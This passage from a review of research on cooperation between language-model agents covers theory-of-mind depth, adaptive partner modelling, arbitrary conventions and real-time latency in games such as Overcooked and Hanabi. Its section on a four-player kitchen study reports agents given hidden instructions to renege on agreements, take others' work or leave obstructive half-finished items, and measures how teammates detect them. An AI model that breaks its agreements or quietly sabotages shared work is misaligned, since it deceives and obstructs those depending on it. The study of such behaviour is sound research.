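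This rule depends on the game. If the players scored by making the same choice, players of order 1 and order 2 would both reply to A with A, so depth would make no difference. In other games, two players of equal order can cooperate well. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, simulated a hunt in which either player could catch a rabbit alone, but catching the more valuable stag took both. Two low-order players settled for the rabbit, while two high-order players went for the stag. Alignment in the sense of Mu and colleagues matters when partners have to do different things, as cooks often do.

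In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a language-model "project manager" predicted the actions of four "engineers" on programming tasks. An order-1 manager predicted them better than an order-2 manager in 14 of 20 comparisons and worse in four. Shao and colleagues suggested that the order-2 manager was overthinking. But only the manager was set up to reason about the others, so the engineers were arguably order 0. An order-1 manager assumes order-0 partners, which could explain why it predicted them better.

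### Aligned and misaligned pairs

Mu and colleagues tested every combination of orders 0 to 2, using Llama-3.3-70B for all agents and running each pairing 30 times. The A/B game lasted 15 rounds, with a maximum score of 75. In one version each player saw the partner's last choice, and in the other a count of the partner's past choices. In a grid game, two agents had 30 steps to get past each other in a narrow space. The Overcooked test used a symmetrical version of Cramped Room with a 100-step limit. Failed attempts count as the full 30 or 100 steps. Where a cell has two figures, the agents swapped positions.

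| Orders | A/B game, last choice (points) | A/B game, counts (points) | Narrow grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 (aligned) | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 8.1 / 7.1 | 44.2 / 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 (aligned) | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 7.1 / 7.9 | 48.9 / 51.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 / 0 | 16.0 / 22.0 | 30.0 / 29.9 | 95.0 / 99.1 |

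In the A/B game, the misaligned pairs scored lower than two players tossing coins, who would average 37.5 points. Two order-1 agents, for example, each expected the other to switch after a collision, so both kept their choice and collided again.

The A/B game exaggerates the problem, though. Pairs that succeed once tend to keep their choices, so Mu and colleagues started every game from a collision. With random opening choices, about half of the pairs would have coordinated by luck. The language model also ran at a low temperature, which makes its answers nearly deterministic, so 30 runs of such a simple game are nearly one run repeated. The Overcooked result is more informative because the agents had many more ways to avoid or resolve a conflict, and the misaligned pairs still rarely finished in time.

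### An agent that estimates its partner's order

An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can try to learn it. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent, A-ToM, simulates three versions of its partner, one for each order from 0 to 2. Each simulation predicts the partner's next action. The agent uses the simulations' past accuracy to decide which prediction to trust, then has the language model choose an action that fits that prediction. After seeing what the partner did, it updates the accuracy record of all three simulations.

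Mu and colleagues tried two standard rules for choosing among the predictions. Follow-the-Leader counts the errors L of each simulated order k and trusts the one with the fewest:

Lₖ ← Lₖ + 1 if prediction k was wrong

Hedge gives each order a weight w, which starts at 1 and shrinks after an error:

wₖ ← wₖ × exp(−η × ℓₖ)

Here ℓₖ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and η is the learning rate, which Mu and colleagues set to 1. The agent divides each weight by the sum of the three to get probabilities, then samples a simulation with those probabilities.

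Suppose the simulations of orders 0, 1 and 2 predict A, B and A, and the partner plays A. The weight of order 1 falls to exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the others stay at 1. Dividing by the total of 2.37 gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Orders 0 and 2 will stay tied however often the partner plays A, because they make the same prediction. The tie doesn't matter here, since B is the right reply to both.

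Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found the same ambiguity in a bargaining game that researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning. They designed games in which each level leads to a different action, then tested four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54%, usually because it stopped one level short. When the models had to infer the level from 30 past moves, all four scored between 81% and 91% in one game, between 10% and 18% in another, and below 3% in a third.

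Although these games were not cooperative, the results support A-ToM's division of work, in which the language model only has to act out a partner of a stated order and ordinary code infers that order from the record. Stopping one level short would still be a serious error in the A/B game, because it would change an A to a B.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Both rules have mathematical guarantees on regret, which is the number of wrong predictions the agent relies on minus the number made by the best single simulation over the whole game. For T decisions and N simulations, Mu and colleagues cite a bound of order log T for Follow-the-Leader in stable conditions, and a worst-case bound of order √(T log N) for Hedge.

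De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) explain what these guarantees require in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*. Follow-the-Leader's regret is at most the number of times one simulation overtakes another. If one simulation is clearly the best, the lead soon stops changing. But if two simulations are right in alternate rounds, the rule can follow the wrong one every time, and its regret grows to about T/2.

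Hedge avoids this by choosing at random, but its expected regret depends on the learning rate:

regret ≤ ln N / η + η × T / 8

With three simulations, 15 rounds and η = 1, the bound is 2.97 extra errors, close to the 2.87 at the best learning rate. Over 100 steps the bound is 13.6, compared with 7.4 at the best rate. Hedge therefore has the square-root guarantee only if the designer lowers η for longer games, but the published algorithm keeps it at 1.

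The guarantees also take the partner's moves as given. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) points out that ordinary regret means much less when the other side reacts to the player, because it compares the player's score with what different moves would have earned if the other side had still responded to the original ones. Low regret would show that A-ToM predicted its partner well, but the two could still have scored more by playing differently.

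### How well the adaptive agent played

The next table gives A-ToM's results with each kind of partner. The ranges cover both positions and, for the A/B game, both versions.

| Partner | A/B game, Follow-the-Leader | A/B game, Hedge | Overcooked, Follow-the-Leader | Overcooked, Hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 0 | 75 | 72.5–73.3 | 43.5–45.3 | 46.6–47.5 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70.0–70.3 | 51.8–52.2 | 53.2–57.6 |
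| Order 2 | 75 | 72.3–73.0 | 45.3–47.7 | 46.0–47.8 |
| Another A-ToM | 0 | 64.3–68.2 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

With partners of a fixed order, A-ToM did nearly as well as an agent that had the right order from the start. In one Overcooked game, it learned from a near-collision at step 5, when both cooks were heading for the pot. An order-0 partner tried to enter the same square, so A-ToM gave way on the next step. An order-1 partner waited, so A-ToM went ahead.

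The zero for two Follow-the-Leader agents follows from the rule itself. A-ToM lost exactly one round with order-1 partners and none with the others, which suggests that it uses the order-0 prediction when the simulations are tied. If A is the order-0 choice in each round, two copies both predict A at first and play B. B matches the order-1 prediction, so both copies next predict B and play A. Every simulation then has one error, and the cycle starts again. Over 15 rounds, each copy follows 15 wrong predictions, while its order-1 simulation makes only seven errors. The regret is 8, about half the number of rounds, as in the worst case that de Rooij and colleagues describe.

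Two copies of Hedge escape the cycle because their random choices eventually differ. But an agent without any theory of mind could get the same benefit in the A/B game by tossing a coin after each collision and repeating its choice after each success. It would lose about one round on average and score about 70, provided its partner also kept a successful choice. The A/B game therefore shows that misalignment can be harmful, but it is weak evidence that estimating the partner's order is the best remedy.

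Mu and colleagues also ran a cross-play test in Overcooked with a greedy planning program and an agent trained by PBT. A-ToM finished in an average of 48.1 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49.2 with Hedge, compared with 49.1 for the PBT agent, 54.1 for the greedy program and 56.0 to 64.6 for the fixed-order agents. A-ToM was about as fast as the PBT agent on average, but A-ToM's times varied less.

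A-ToM mostly treated the greedy and PBT agents as order 0. With Hedge, the average weights for the PBT agent were 0.55 for order 0, 0.09 for order 1 and 0.36 for order 2. Because orders 0 and 2 often predict the same action, the weights show only that the two agents rarely behaved like order 1. They don't establish Mu and colleagues' conclusion that neither agent has genuine theory of mind.

### When alignment matters less

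Mu and colleagues expected alignment to matter less when several actions would work or when the agents chose less consistently. They added a third option, C, to the game so that every choice by one player had two good replies. They also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. When players saw the last choice, misaligned pairs scored 40.5 to 66.0 and aligned pairs scored 46.5 to 74.0.

Random play would average 50 points in this version, so one aligned pair, order 1 with order 2, did slightly worse than chance in one of its two positions. Because the experiment changed both conditions at once, it can't show which mattered more. A real kitchen usually has several useful things to do, so misalignment may matter less there than in the symmetrical room with one pot.

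### The cost of simulating several partners

Simulating a partner who reasons more deeply takes more queries because each simulation contains another. Simulating an order-0 partner takes one query. An order-1 partner takes two, one to predict the agent's action and one to choose a reply, and an order-2 partner takes three. A-ToM uses one more query to choose its own action, for a total of seven per decision, or six if it reuses a prediction that two simulations share.

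In Overcooked, A-ToM also chooses individual moves, whereas ProAgent chooses whole skills. At seven queries per step, a 48-step game would take A-ToM more than 300 queries. Some can run in parallel, but at least four per step must run in sequence, so the time per query matters a great deal. Leaving out order 2 would save three of the seven queries without hurting performance in the A/B game.

### Do real partners have a stable order?

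Both of A-ToM's rules count old and new errors equally. If order 1 has made ten more errors than order 0 and the partner then switches to order 1, the agent needs ten rounds of contrary evidence before the two error counts are equal. Gradually discounting old errors would help, as it does for partners who change type.

Some language-model partners may not need this. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People typically contribute less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models keep one level of reasoning throughout a game and don't revise their beliefs about the others. The evidence is indirect, since contributions can stay flat for other reasons.

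People seem to be much less predictable. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 553 people playing versions of rock, paper, scissors. Some faced artificial opponents whose order could change every 40 rounds without warning. More than 95% of these players adapted to their opponents, and about 80% did so successfully at orders 0, 1 and 2. They were trying to outwit an opponent, so they may behave differently with a teammate. But if people also adapt when they cooperate, A-ToM's games with a copy of itself are a better guide to human partners than its games with fixed-order partners, and Follow-the-Leader looks risky.

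No learning rule can solve this problem completely. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give the example of a partner who cooperates fully, for 2 points a round, until the agent makes one particular move, and then switches permanently to a safe action worth 1. If the agent can't tell which of two moves will cause this, the best average it can guarantee is 1.5. They also prove that in some repeated games the difficulty remains even with partners who always forgive early mistakes. Such a partner can keep increasing the time it takes to respond, so the agent never learns what a strategy would earn in the long run.

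A designer can also prepare an agent for partners of several orders without having it explicitly estimate each partner's order. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained five levels of agent, each to play well with the level below, starting from a partner that moved at random. Training the levels one after another gave the top level a cross-play score of 17.17 out of 25, because each level picked up the quirks of the finished agent below it. Training them all at once raised this to 22.14. A further agent, trained alongside them to play with all the levels, scored 23.29. It scored only 16.59 with a program that imitated human players, so preparing for several depths of reasoning did not fully prepare it for the way people play.

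## When inferences about a partner go wrong

Agents trained by self-play often score much lower with a new partner. Early tests suggested that language-model agents largely avoid this problem. In *LLM-Coordination*, a benchmark first released in 2023, Agashe, Fan and colleagues concluded that such agents are robust to unseen partners. The table shows their main evidence from Overcooked. Behaviour-cloned agents stand in for humans, and the trained agent had practised with a model of human play. Cells with two figures give the scores from the two starting positions.

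| Layout | GPT-4-turbo with a copy of itself | GPT-4-turbo with a human stand-in | Trained agent with a human stand-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 173.3 | 160 / 160 | 156.4 / 163.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260.0 | 180 / 200 | 72.6 / 178.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 160 / 140 | 126.4 / 129.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 180.0 | 120 / 80 | 58.9 / 76.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 160.0 | 140 / 100 | 69.5 / 57.6 |

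GPT-4-turbo beat the trained agent in nine of the ten comparisons, but each of its scores with a stand-in comes from a single game. It did worse with stand-ins than with a copy of itself in four of the five layouts. The largest drop was in Forced Coordination, from 180 to an average of 100, though the stand-ins' poor play in that layout probably explains part of it.

The other evidence came from Hanabi, where GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 points with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with two unfamiliar agents. An agent trained by self-play fell from 23.7 to 11.3 and 8.0 with the same partners. This was a fairly easy test for GPT-4-turbo, because the unfamiliar agents were trained with off-belief learning, a method that avoids arbitrary conventions. GPT-4-turbo's score also had less room to fall, since it played much worse than the trained agent from the start.

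*LLM-Coordination* also includes 198 multiple-choice questions about situations in its games. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but no model reached 40% on questions about the best next action for the team.

### Choosing between equally good conventions

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller games, which make it easier to see why a pair fails. In one, Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

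Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob then sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair scores 5. She can also signal without losing points by turning on a light on Bob's side or leaving it off. If both players take "on" to mean the same animal, they score the full 10. Alice can instead end the game and score 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and score half a point.

If Bob acts on the signal and reads it as Alice intended with probability p, the expected score is

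10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

With an even chance of agreement, the signal is worth 0. Signalling beats removing the wall only if that chance is above 0.75. Alice has no basis for such confidence in a stranger, because "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions.

The prompts told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim to do well with them. Most pairs still scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, which made signalling risky. It also noted that removing the wall was very safe, but it went for the 10 points and settled on "light on = cat" as the usual meaning. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, never considered declining to guess. It decided that the natural convention was "light on = dog" and guessed wrong.

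Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention consistently, so it did well with copies of itself and badly with other models. Three other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures both to weak theory of mind and to agents not noticing that no shared convention exists, but they acknowledge that the game can't distinguish between these explanations. Gemini signalled even though its reasoning identified the choice as arbitrary, which suggests that reluctance to give up reward for the safe option also matters.

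The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast on nine small tasks, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They report high failure rates in seven of the nine, ranging from 4% for Grok in a ten-round signalling game to 53% in Cat and Dog. They argue that failures should be close to zero in tasks this simple. Since both players used the same model, differences between models can't explain these failures.

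Agents can also write a program for both roles before the game instead of choosing each action as they play. In Cat and Dog, programs from five models averaged 9.75 points when the same program controlled both players, but −0.51 when the players used programs from different models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 across three pairings of its own programs from separate runs, so these programs usually contained opposite conventions.

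Other studies of mixed pairs report more encouraging results. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports Hanabi scores of 14.9 for teams of Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of o4-mini. Mixed teams scored in between, without the sharp drop typical of reinforcement-learning agents. But the scoring may hide some failures. Hayler and colleagues point out that teams kept their points after losing all their lives, while earlier work on unfamiliar partners usually scored such games as zero. In their own smaller version of Hanabi, they found that most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. For example, one player would assume that every hinted card was safe to play when the other had not meant that.

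The problem remains even when partners can talk. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) paired language models to solve mazes through conversation, and a strong model with a weaker partner did worse than two copies of the strong model. Who spoke first also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, possibly because the second speaker tended to copy the first one's way of describing the maze.

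*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates the difficulty of combining information from the difficulty of working together. A single agent given both halves of the information recovered 93% to 99% of its score on the undivided task. Two agents with one half each lost much more, and coordination accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss.

### More reasoning and newer models

Extra reasoning could help an agent notice that a convention is arbitrary, or help it invent a reason for the one it prefers. Hayler and colleagues found signs of both. With GPT-5 mini, the average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often produced a shared convention that did not exist. Three larger and newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer:

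| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the older GPT-5.2, which removed the wall about 75% of the time. Similarly, the small Qwen3-14B chose the safe action in more than 95% of cases, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always used the light. By contrast, the newer Gemini did better than its predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own convention, but Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, scoring exactly 5 each time.

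General ability was also a poor guide to teamwork in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which tested eight models in teams of ten identical agents. The number of tasks a team completed was uncorrelated with its model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the rating alone isn't enough to choose a good teammate.

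### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a game without changing its actions or payoffs shouldn't affect how an agent plays. Hayler and colleagues tested this by replacing "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light". GPT models then removed the wall more often, while two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it less often. Translating the rules into German also changed the models' choices. Qwen3-14B, for instance, became more likely to end the game for 1 point.

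In another test, the prompt told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself. Unlike a translation, this information is relevant, because two copies that reason in the same way might arrive at the same convention and score 10. Signalling could therefore be sensible. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and in the rest it turned the light on for both animals. Since the light is the same for both, a partner who acts on it is only guessing and scores 0 on average.

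Agents that wrote programs often chose conventions by what they took to be alphabetical order. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so used "on" for cat, although "off" comes before "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Wording can also distract agents from the better choice. In a game where players had to choose the same lever, one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

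Sometimes, however, labels help unfamiliar partners coordinate. In another game, the first player could signal a card numbered 1 or 2 by choosing action A or C. Successful signalling scored 10, and a safe alternative scored 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A conventional algorithm that ignores the labels would have chosen the safe alternative and scored 8.

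Agents that play Overcooked, such as ProAgent, also receive the game as text, so similar changes in wording could affect them, but these experiments didn't include that game.

### Written principles for avoiding arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues propose that independent developers agree on a short set of general principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in their agents' prompts. The definition doesn't specify what a light or any other signal means. Their hand-written version instructs an agent to avoid actions that depend on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on roles that two interchangeable players could swap.

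In Cat and Dog, this rules out both uses of the light and leads Alice to remove the wall. The researchers tested the principles with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points without the principles, while every pair scored exactly 5 in all of its games with them. When the agents instead received worked examples from three other games, pairs of different models averaged 4.8, but the averages of individual pairs ranged from −1 to 7. Each pair played only five games, so the principles' advantage over the examples is mainly in reliability.

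The next table shows the effect of the same principles when a model played with a copy of itself. Each cell gives the result without the principles, then with them. The ten-round game is similar to Cat and Dog. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses, with a 1,000-point penalty, if both stay on it too long.

| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, score |
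| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and Dog | 53% / 0% | −0.75 / 5.00 | 9% / 0% | 4.50 / 5.00 |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% / 0% | 95.8 / 50.0 | 16% / 0% | 82.7 / 50.0 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% / 30% | −149.7 / −15.9 | 10% / 10% | −13.0 / −13.7 |

The principles reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2, but they can make agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, a pair that misreads the first signal can learn from the result and coordinate from then on, for a total of −10 + 9 × 10 = 80 points. Agents with the principles took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50. This matters for cooking games, where partners also have many chances to learn from each other.

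A different weakness appears in Brittle Bridge, where one player has to go first but the choice of who does is arbitrary. With the principles, each Grok agent sometimes waited for the other to step onto the bridge. Grok's average score still improved because waiting lowers the score far less than a collapse does.

The principles helped less when agents wrote programs. In Cat and Dog, they raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46. The only other clear improvement was in the game with the red arrow. They also didn't raise the scores of agents playing the small version of Hanabi.

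The researchers then automated the search for better principles:

1. GPT-5.4 writes five starting versions.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge without seeing the principles. A critic model checks each program against them and rewrites any that break them.
3. Each revised program plays with programs from other runs, and the average result becomes the score for that version of the principles.
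4. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 edits one of the best versions, for example by adding or rewording a point. The edit must beat the original in a quick test on one game before it gets a full test on both.
5. The search discards a version if another is at least as good in both games and better in one.

The winning text was about a third as long as the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations the partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. When Grok 4.1 Fast chose its actions during play, it did better with this text than with the hand-written one. Results also improved modestly when programs from different models played together, but not when the programs came from separate runs of the same model.

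All this assumes that developers can agree on the text and that both agents will follow it. Human players in a cooking game won't have read it, and most trained agents can't take text as input. In Cat and Dog, the principles could still help if only one player follows them, because after Alice removes the wall, Bob only has to name the animal he sees. Cooking games often have no similar action that works with almost any partner.

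### Why hand-offs are hard

A wrong guess about a partner does less harm when the partners can continue without each other. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) notes that each cook in Asymmetric Advantages can finish a soup alone. If both cooks start preparing a dish for the same soup, they waste one trip, and they can use the extra dish for the next soup.

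In the Forced Coordination layout, the cook with the ingredients may wrongly infer that its partner needs a dish and put one on the shared counter. The partner needs an onion but can't reach the dispenser, so it has to wait, and the dish takes up counter space. The first cook may not detect the mistake. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe this layout as especially sensitive to roles and hand-off conventions.

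Mistakes also add up, because each soup needs four hand-offs across the counter, three for onions and one for a dish. If each hand-off goes smoothly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all four go smoothly is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At 0.7 per hand-off, it falls to 0.24. One mistake usually delays a soup rather than ruining it, but both cooks may lose time.

When each soup needs work from both cooks, a skilled cook can't compensate for a poor partner. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that the weaker agent limits the team's performance. For example, if one cook works fast enough for eight soups per game and the other for two, together they deliver at most two, whereas they could deliver ten by working independently.

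*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for cooperation with unseen partners, includes a modified kitchen called Bothway Coordination, which gives both cooks access to onions and pots. This reduces the long waits of Forced Coordination and lets the cooks share the work in more ways.

An experiment by Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggests that acting on a prediction of the partner's behaviour may sometimes lower an agent's score in Forced Coordination. They compared two versions of their decision-tree agent. The full version used its prediction to choose each action. In the other, the language model considered the partner only when writing the tree. In Forced Coordination, the full version scored 62.7 and 35.6 in the two positions, compared with 66.0 and 44.1 for the other version. In Counter Circuit, the full version scored higher, with 117.8 and 116.0 against 110.7 and 114.0. These differences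 are all smaller than the variation between games, so they are only weak evidence.

### Teammates who don't help

The agents so far assume that their partner is trying to help, even if clumsily. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested what happens when one isn't. They built a four-player version of Overcooked in which language-model agents have fixed roles and can chat while they work. In most of their 720 games, Player 2 received hidden instructions to behave in one of three unhelpful ways:

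- The Reneger agrees to do something and then does something else.
- The Misallocator does useful work that belongs to another player.
- The Disruptor leaves half-finished items on inconvenient tables, which slows down the players who need them next.

Each broke its assigned rule about 30% of the time. The table shows average results with standard monitoring instructions and GPT-5.4 mini as all four players. The last two columns give the share of games in which a teammate blamed Player 2 and the share in which a single message both blamed Player 2 and described what was wrong.

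| Player 2 | Soups | Action at which teammates noticed | Blamed Player 2 | Blame and description together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor did the most damage and was the hardest to notice, because each of its moves looked fairly ordinary and the delay appeared later, elsewhere in the kitchen. Teammates almost always blamed Player 2 eventually, but in 64 of the 90 games with a Disruptor, they repeated the same request without adding any new information.

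Nothing the others said could change Player 2's hidden instructions, so the team could recover only by reorganising its own work. Recovery was clearest with the Reneger, where 48% of the corrections consisted of a teammate changing its own plan. An agent that can't talk to its partner could also change its own plan.

Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on combining blame and description in one message. Their evidence is that teams that sent such messages delivered more soups. This correlation could also arise because a Disruptor's damage is harder both to describe and to repair.

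They also tried stronger instructions, telling the agents to identify who was causing a problem and send that player a correction. With a cooperative Player 2, this cut the average from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Agents mistook ordinary delays for misconduct, and each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the accused. The stronger instructions made almost no difference with the Reneger, but raised the score from 5.0 to 6.5 with the Misallocator and from 2.7 to 4.8 with the Disruptor.

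These improvements may be overstated. In the main results, the Disruptor's average under standard instructions is 4.7 soups, not 2.7, and the Misallocator's is 6.3, not 5.0. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Against the higher figures, stronger monitoring would have almost no benefit, while still reducing a cooperative team's output by more than two soups.

The Disruptor also did the most damage and took teammates the longest to notice when the researchers switched to other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5. In a small pilot, they moved the Disruptor to the later stages of cooking, where players are expected to help others at first. Teammates then took 118 to 138 actions to identify it because they initially blamed the players who supplied the ingredients.

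## The delay caused by reasoning during play

Latency, the time between requesting a decision and receiving it, can make even a correct inference too late to use. In a real-time game, the partner keeps moving while the language model generates its reply, so the agent may act on an outdated view of the kitchen.

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Overcooked in which each step lasts 0.25 seconds. A ten-second reply from the language model takes 40 steps, twice as long as a soup takes to cook in the standard game. If the agent asks what a partner carrying the third onion to the pot intends to do, the soup could be ready before the answer "put onion in pot" arrives.

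If a partner has a one-in-ten chance of switching tasks at each step, and there are four steps per second, the probability that they are still on the same task is about 0.66 after one second (0.9⁴) and about 0.015 after ten seconds (0.9⁴⁰). A habit, such as usually leaving deliveries to the other cook, lasts longer. If its chance of changing is one in 400 at each step, the probability that it still holds after ten seconds is about 0.90. A slow model can therefore be useful for learning a partner's habits even when it is useless for following their current task.

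The agent also has to rely on each reply until it gets the next one. If each reply takes ten seconds and the agent sends a new request as soon as it gets one, its information is 40 steps old when a reply arrives and 80 steps old by the time the next one replaces it.

*Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) cites evidence that delays above roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds disrupt fluent teamwork between people and robots, although delays of 2 to 5 seconds can be acceptable for deliberate planning.

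### Games that wait for the model

Most tests of language-model agents avoid the problem by using environments that either don't change on their own or pause while the model thinks, as Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Scores from games that pause show how well an agent plays with a partner who waits for it. The pauses can make games much longer. ProAgent's games in the CausalPlan experiments took 40 minutes, but would have lasted 100 seconds at 0.25 seconds a step.

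Human partners won't wait this long, so Zhang, Liang and colleagues left ProAgent out of their live games with 20 volunteers. They tested only versions of their decision tree, which needs no model calls during play.

Wen and colleagues built three games, including a version of Overcooked, that advance at a fixed interval even if the agent is still reasoning. In Overcooked, the agent's cook stands still if the agent hasn't chosen an action in time. They measure the interval in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so that the results don't depend on the speed of the hardware. Token counts predicted running time almost perfectly in their tests, at about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, a model produces only five tokens in a quarter-second step, which is hardly enough to name the partner's task.

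Newer models have not removed the delay. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured running times in Overcooked for several of the agents covered earlier. On the standard layout it used, an agent trained by PBT took 0.23 seconds, ProAgent took 12.7 minutes, and A-ToM, which simulates partners of several orders, took more than three hours. The paper's own system took 4.9 seconds. It plans a long series of actions in one call and replans only when a small network classifies the plan as out of date.

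They also tested some of these systems in Honor of Kings, a game between teams of five, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the language model. The "real-time ratio", where lower means faster, was 15.3 for ProAgent and 21.8 for DPT-Agent, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed for real-time play. SyncPlan's ratio was 7.3 with the same model and 0.83 with a model fine-tuned for the task.

SyncPlan avoids the hardest part of the problem, though, because one planner controls all the cooperating players and never has to infer a partner's intent. DPT-Agent is supposed to keep acting while its language model runs, so its running time of 38 minutes in Overcooked suggests that the game waited for calls to the model. If so, the figure reflects how much computation the agent used but not how late its actions would have been.

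### Language models acting alone

Before building DPT-Agent, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how well language models could run a kitchen alone in their game, which is harder than standard Overcooked. The cook prepares three kinds of burger, worth 15 to 25 points each, and loses 10 points for each order that expires or wrong dish served. Beef left too long in the pan burns and starts a fire.

In this test a cook worked alone, and the language model chose one skill at a time. The researchers compared the models with a finite-state machine, a simple program that switches between a fixed set of situations and follows a rule in each. The table shows typical results over 20 games.

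| Player | Reply time (seconds) | Score | Points earned per skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State machine | 0.00 | 65.0 | 5.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 46.0 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.59 | 31.5 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 24.5 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | −40.0 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.86 | −13.0 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 5.10 | −20.5 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6.69 | −42.5 | 0.38 |

No language model matched the state machine. The smallest models replied quickly but mostly chose useless skills. A cook who never moved scored −40 because four orders expired. Llama 3.2 3B did no better than that, and the largest DeepSeek-R1 model in this test did slightly worse.

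Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a tradeoff between a model's speed and its capability. The reasoning models (o3-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 series) were slow, but the results don't show that these models chose well. They earned fewer points per skill than GPT-4o, which replied in under a second. The delay itself could have caused this, since a choice that made sense 20 steps ago may earn nothing once the kitchen has changed. Running the same models in a paused game would show whether their choices were poor or only late, but the paper reports no such test.

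### Combining fast and slow decisions

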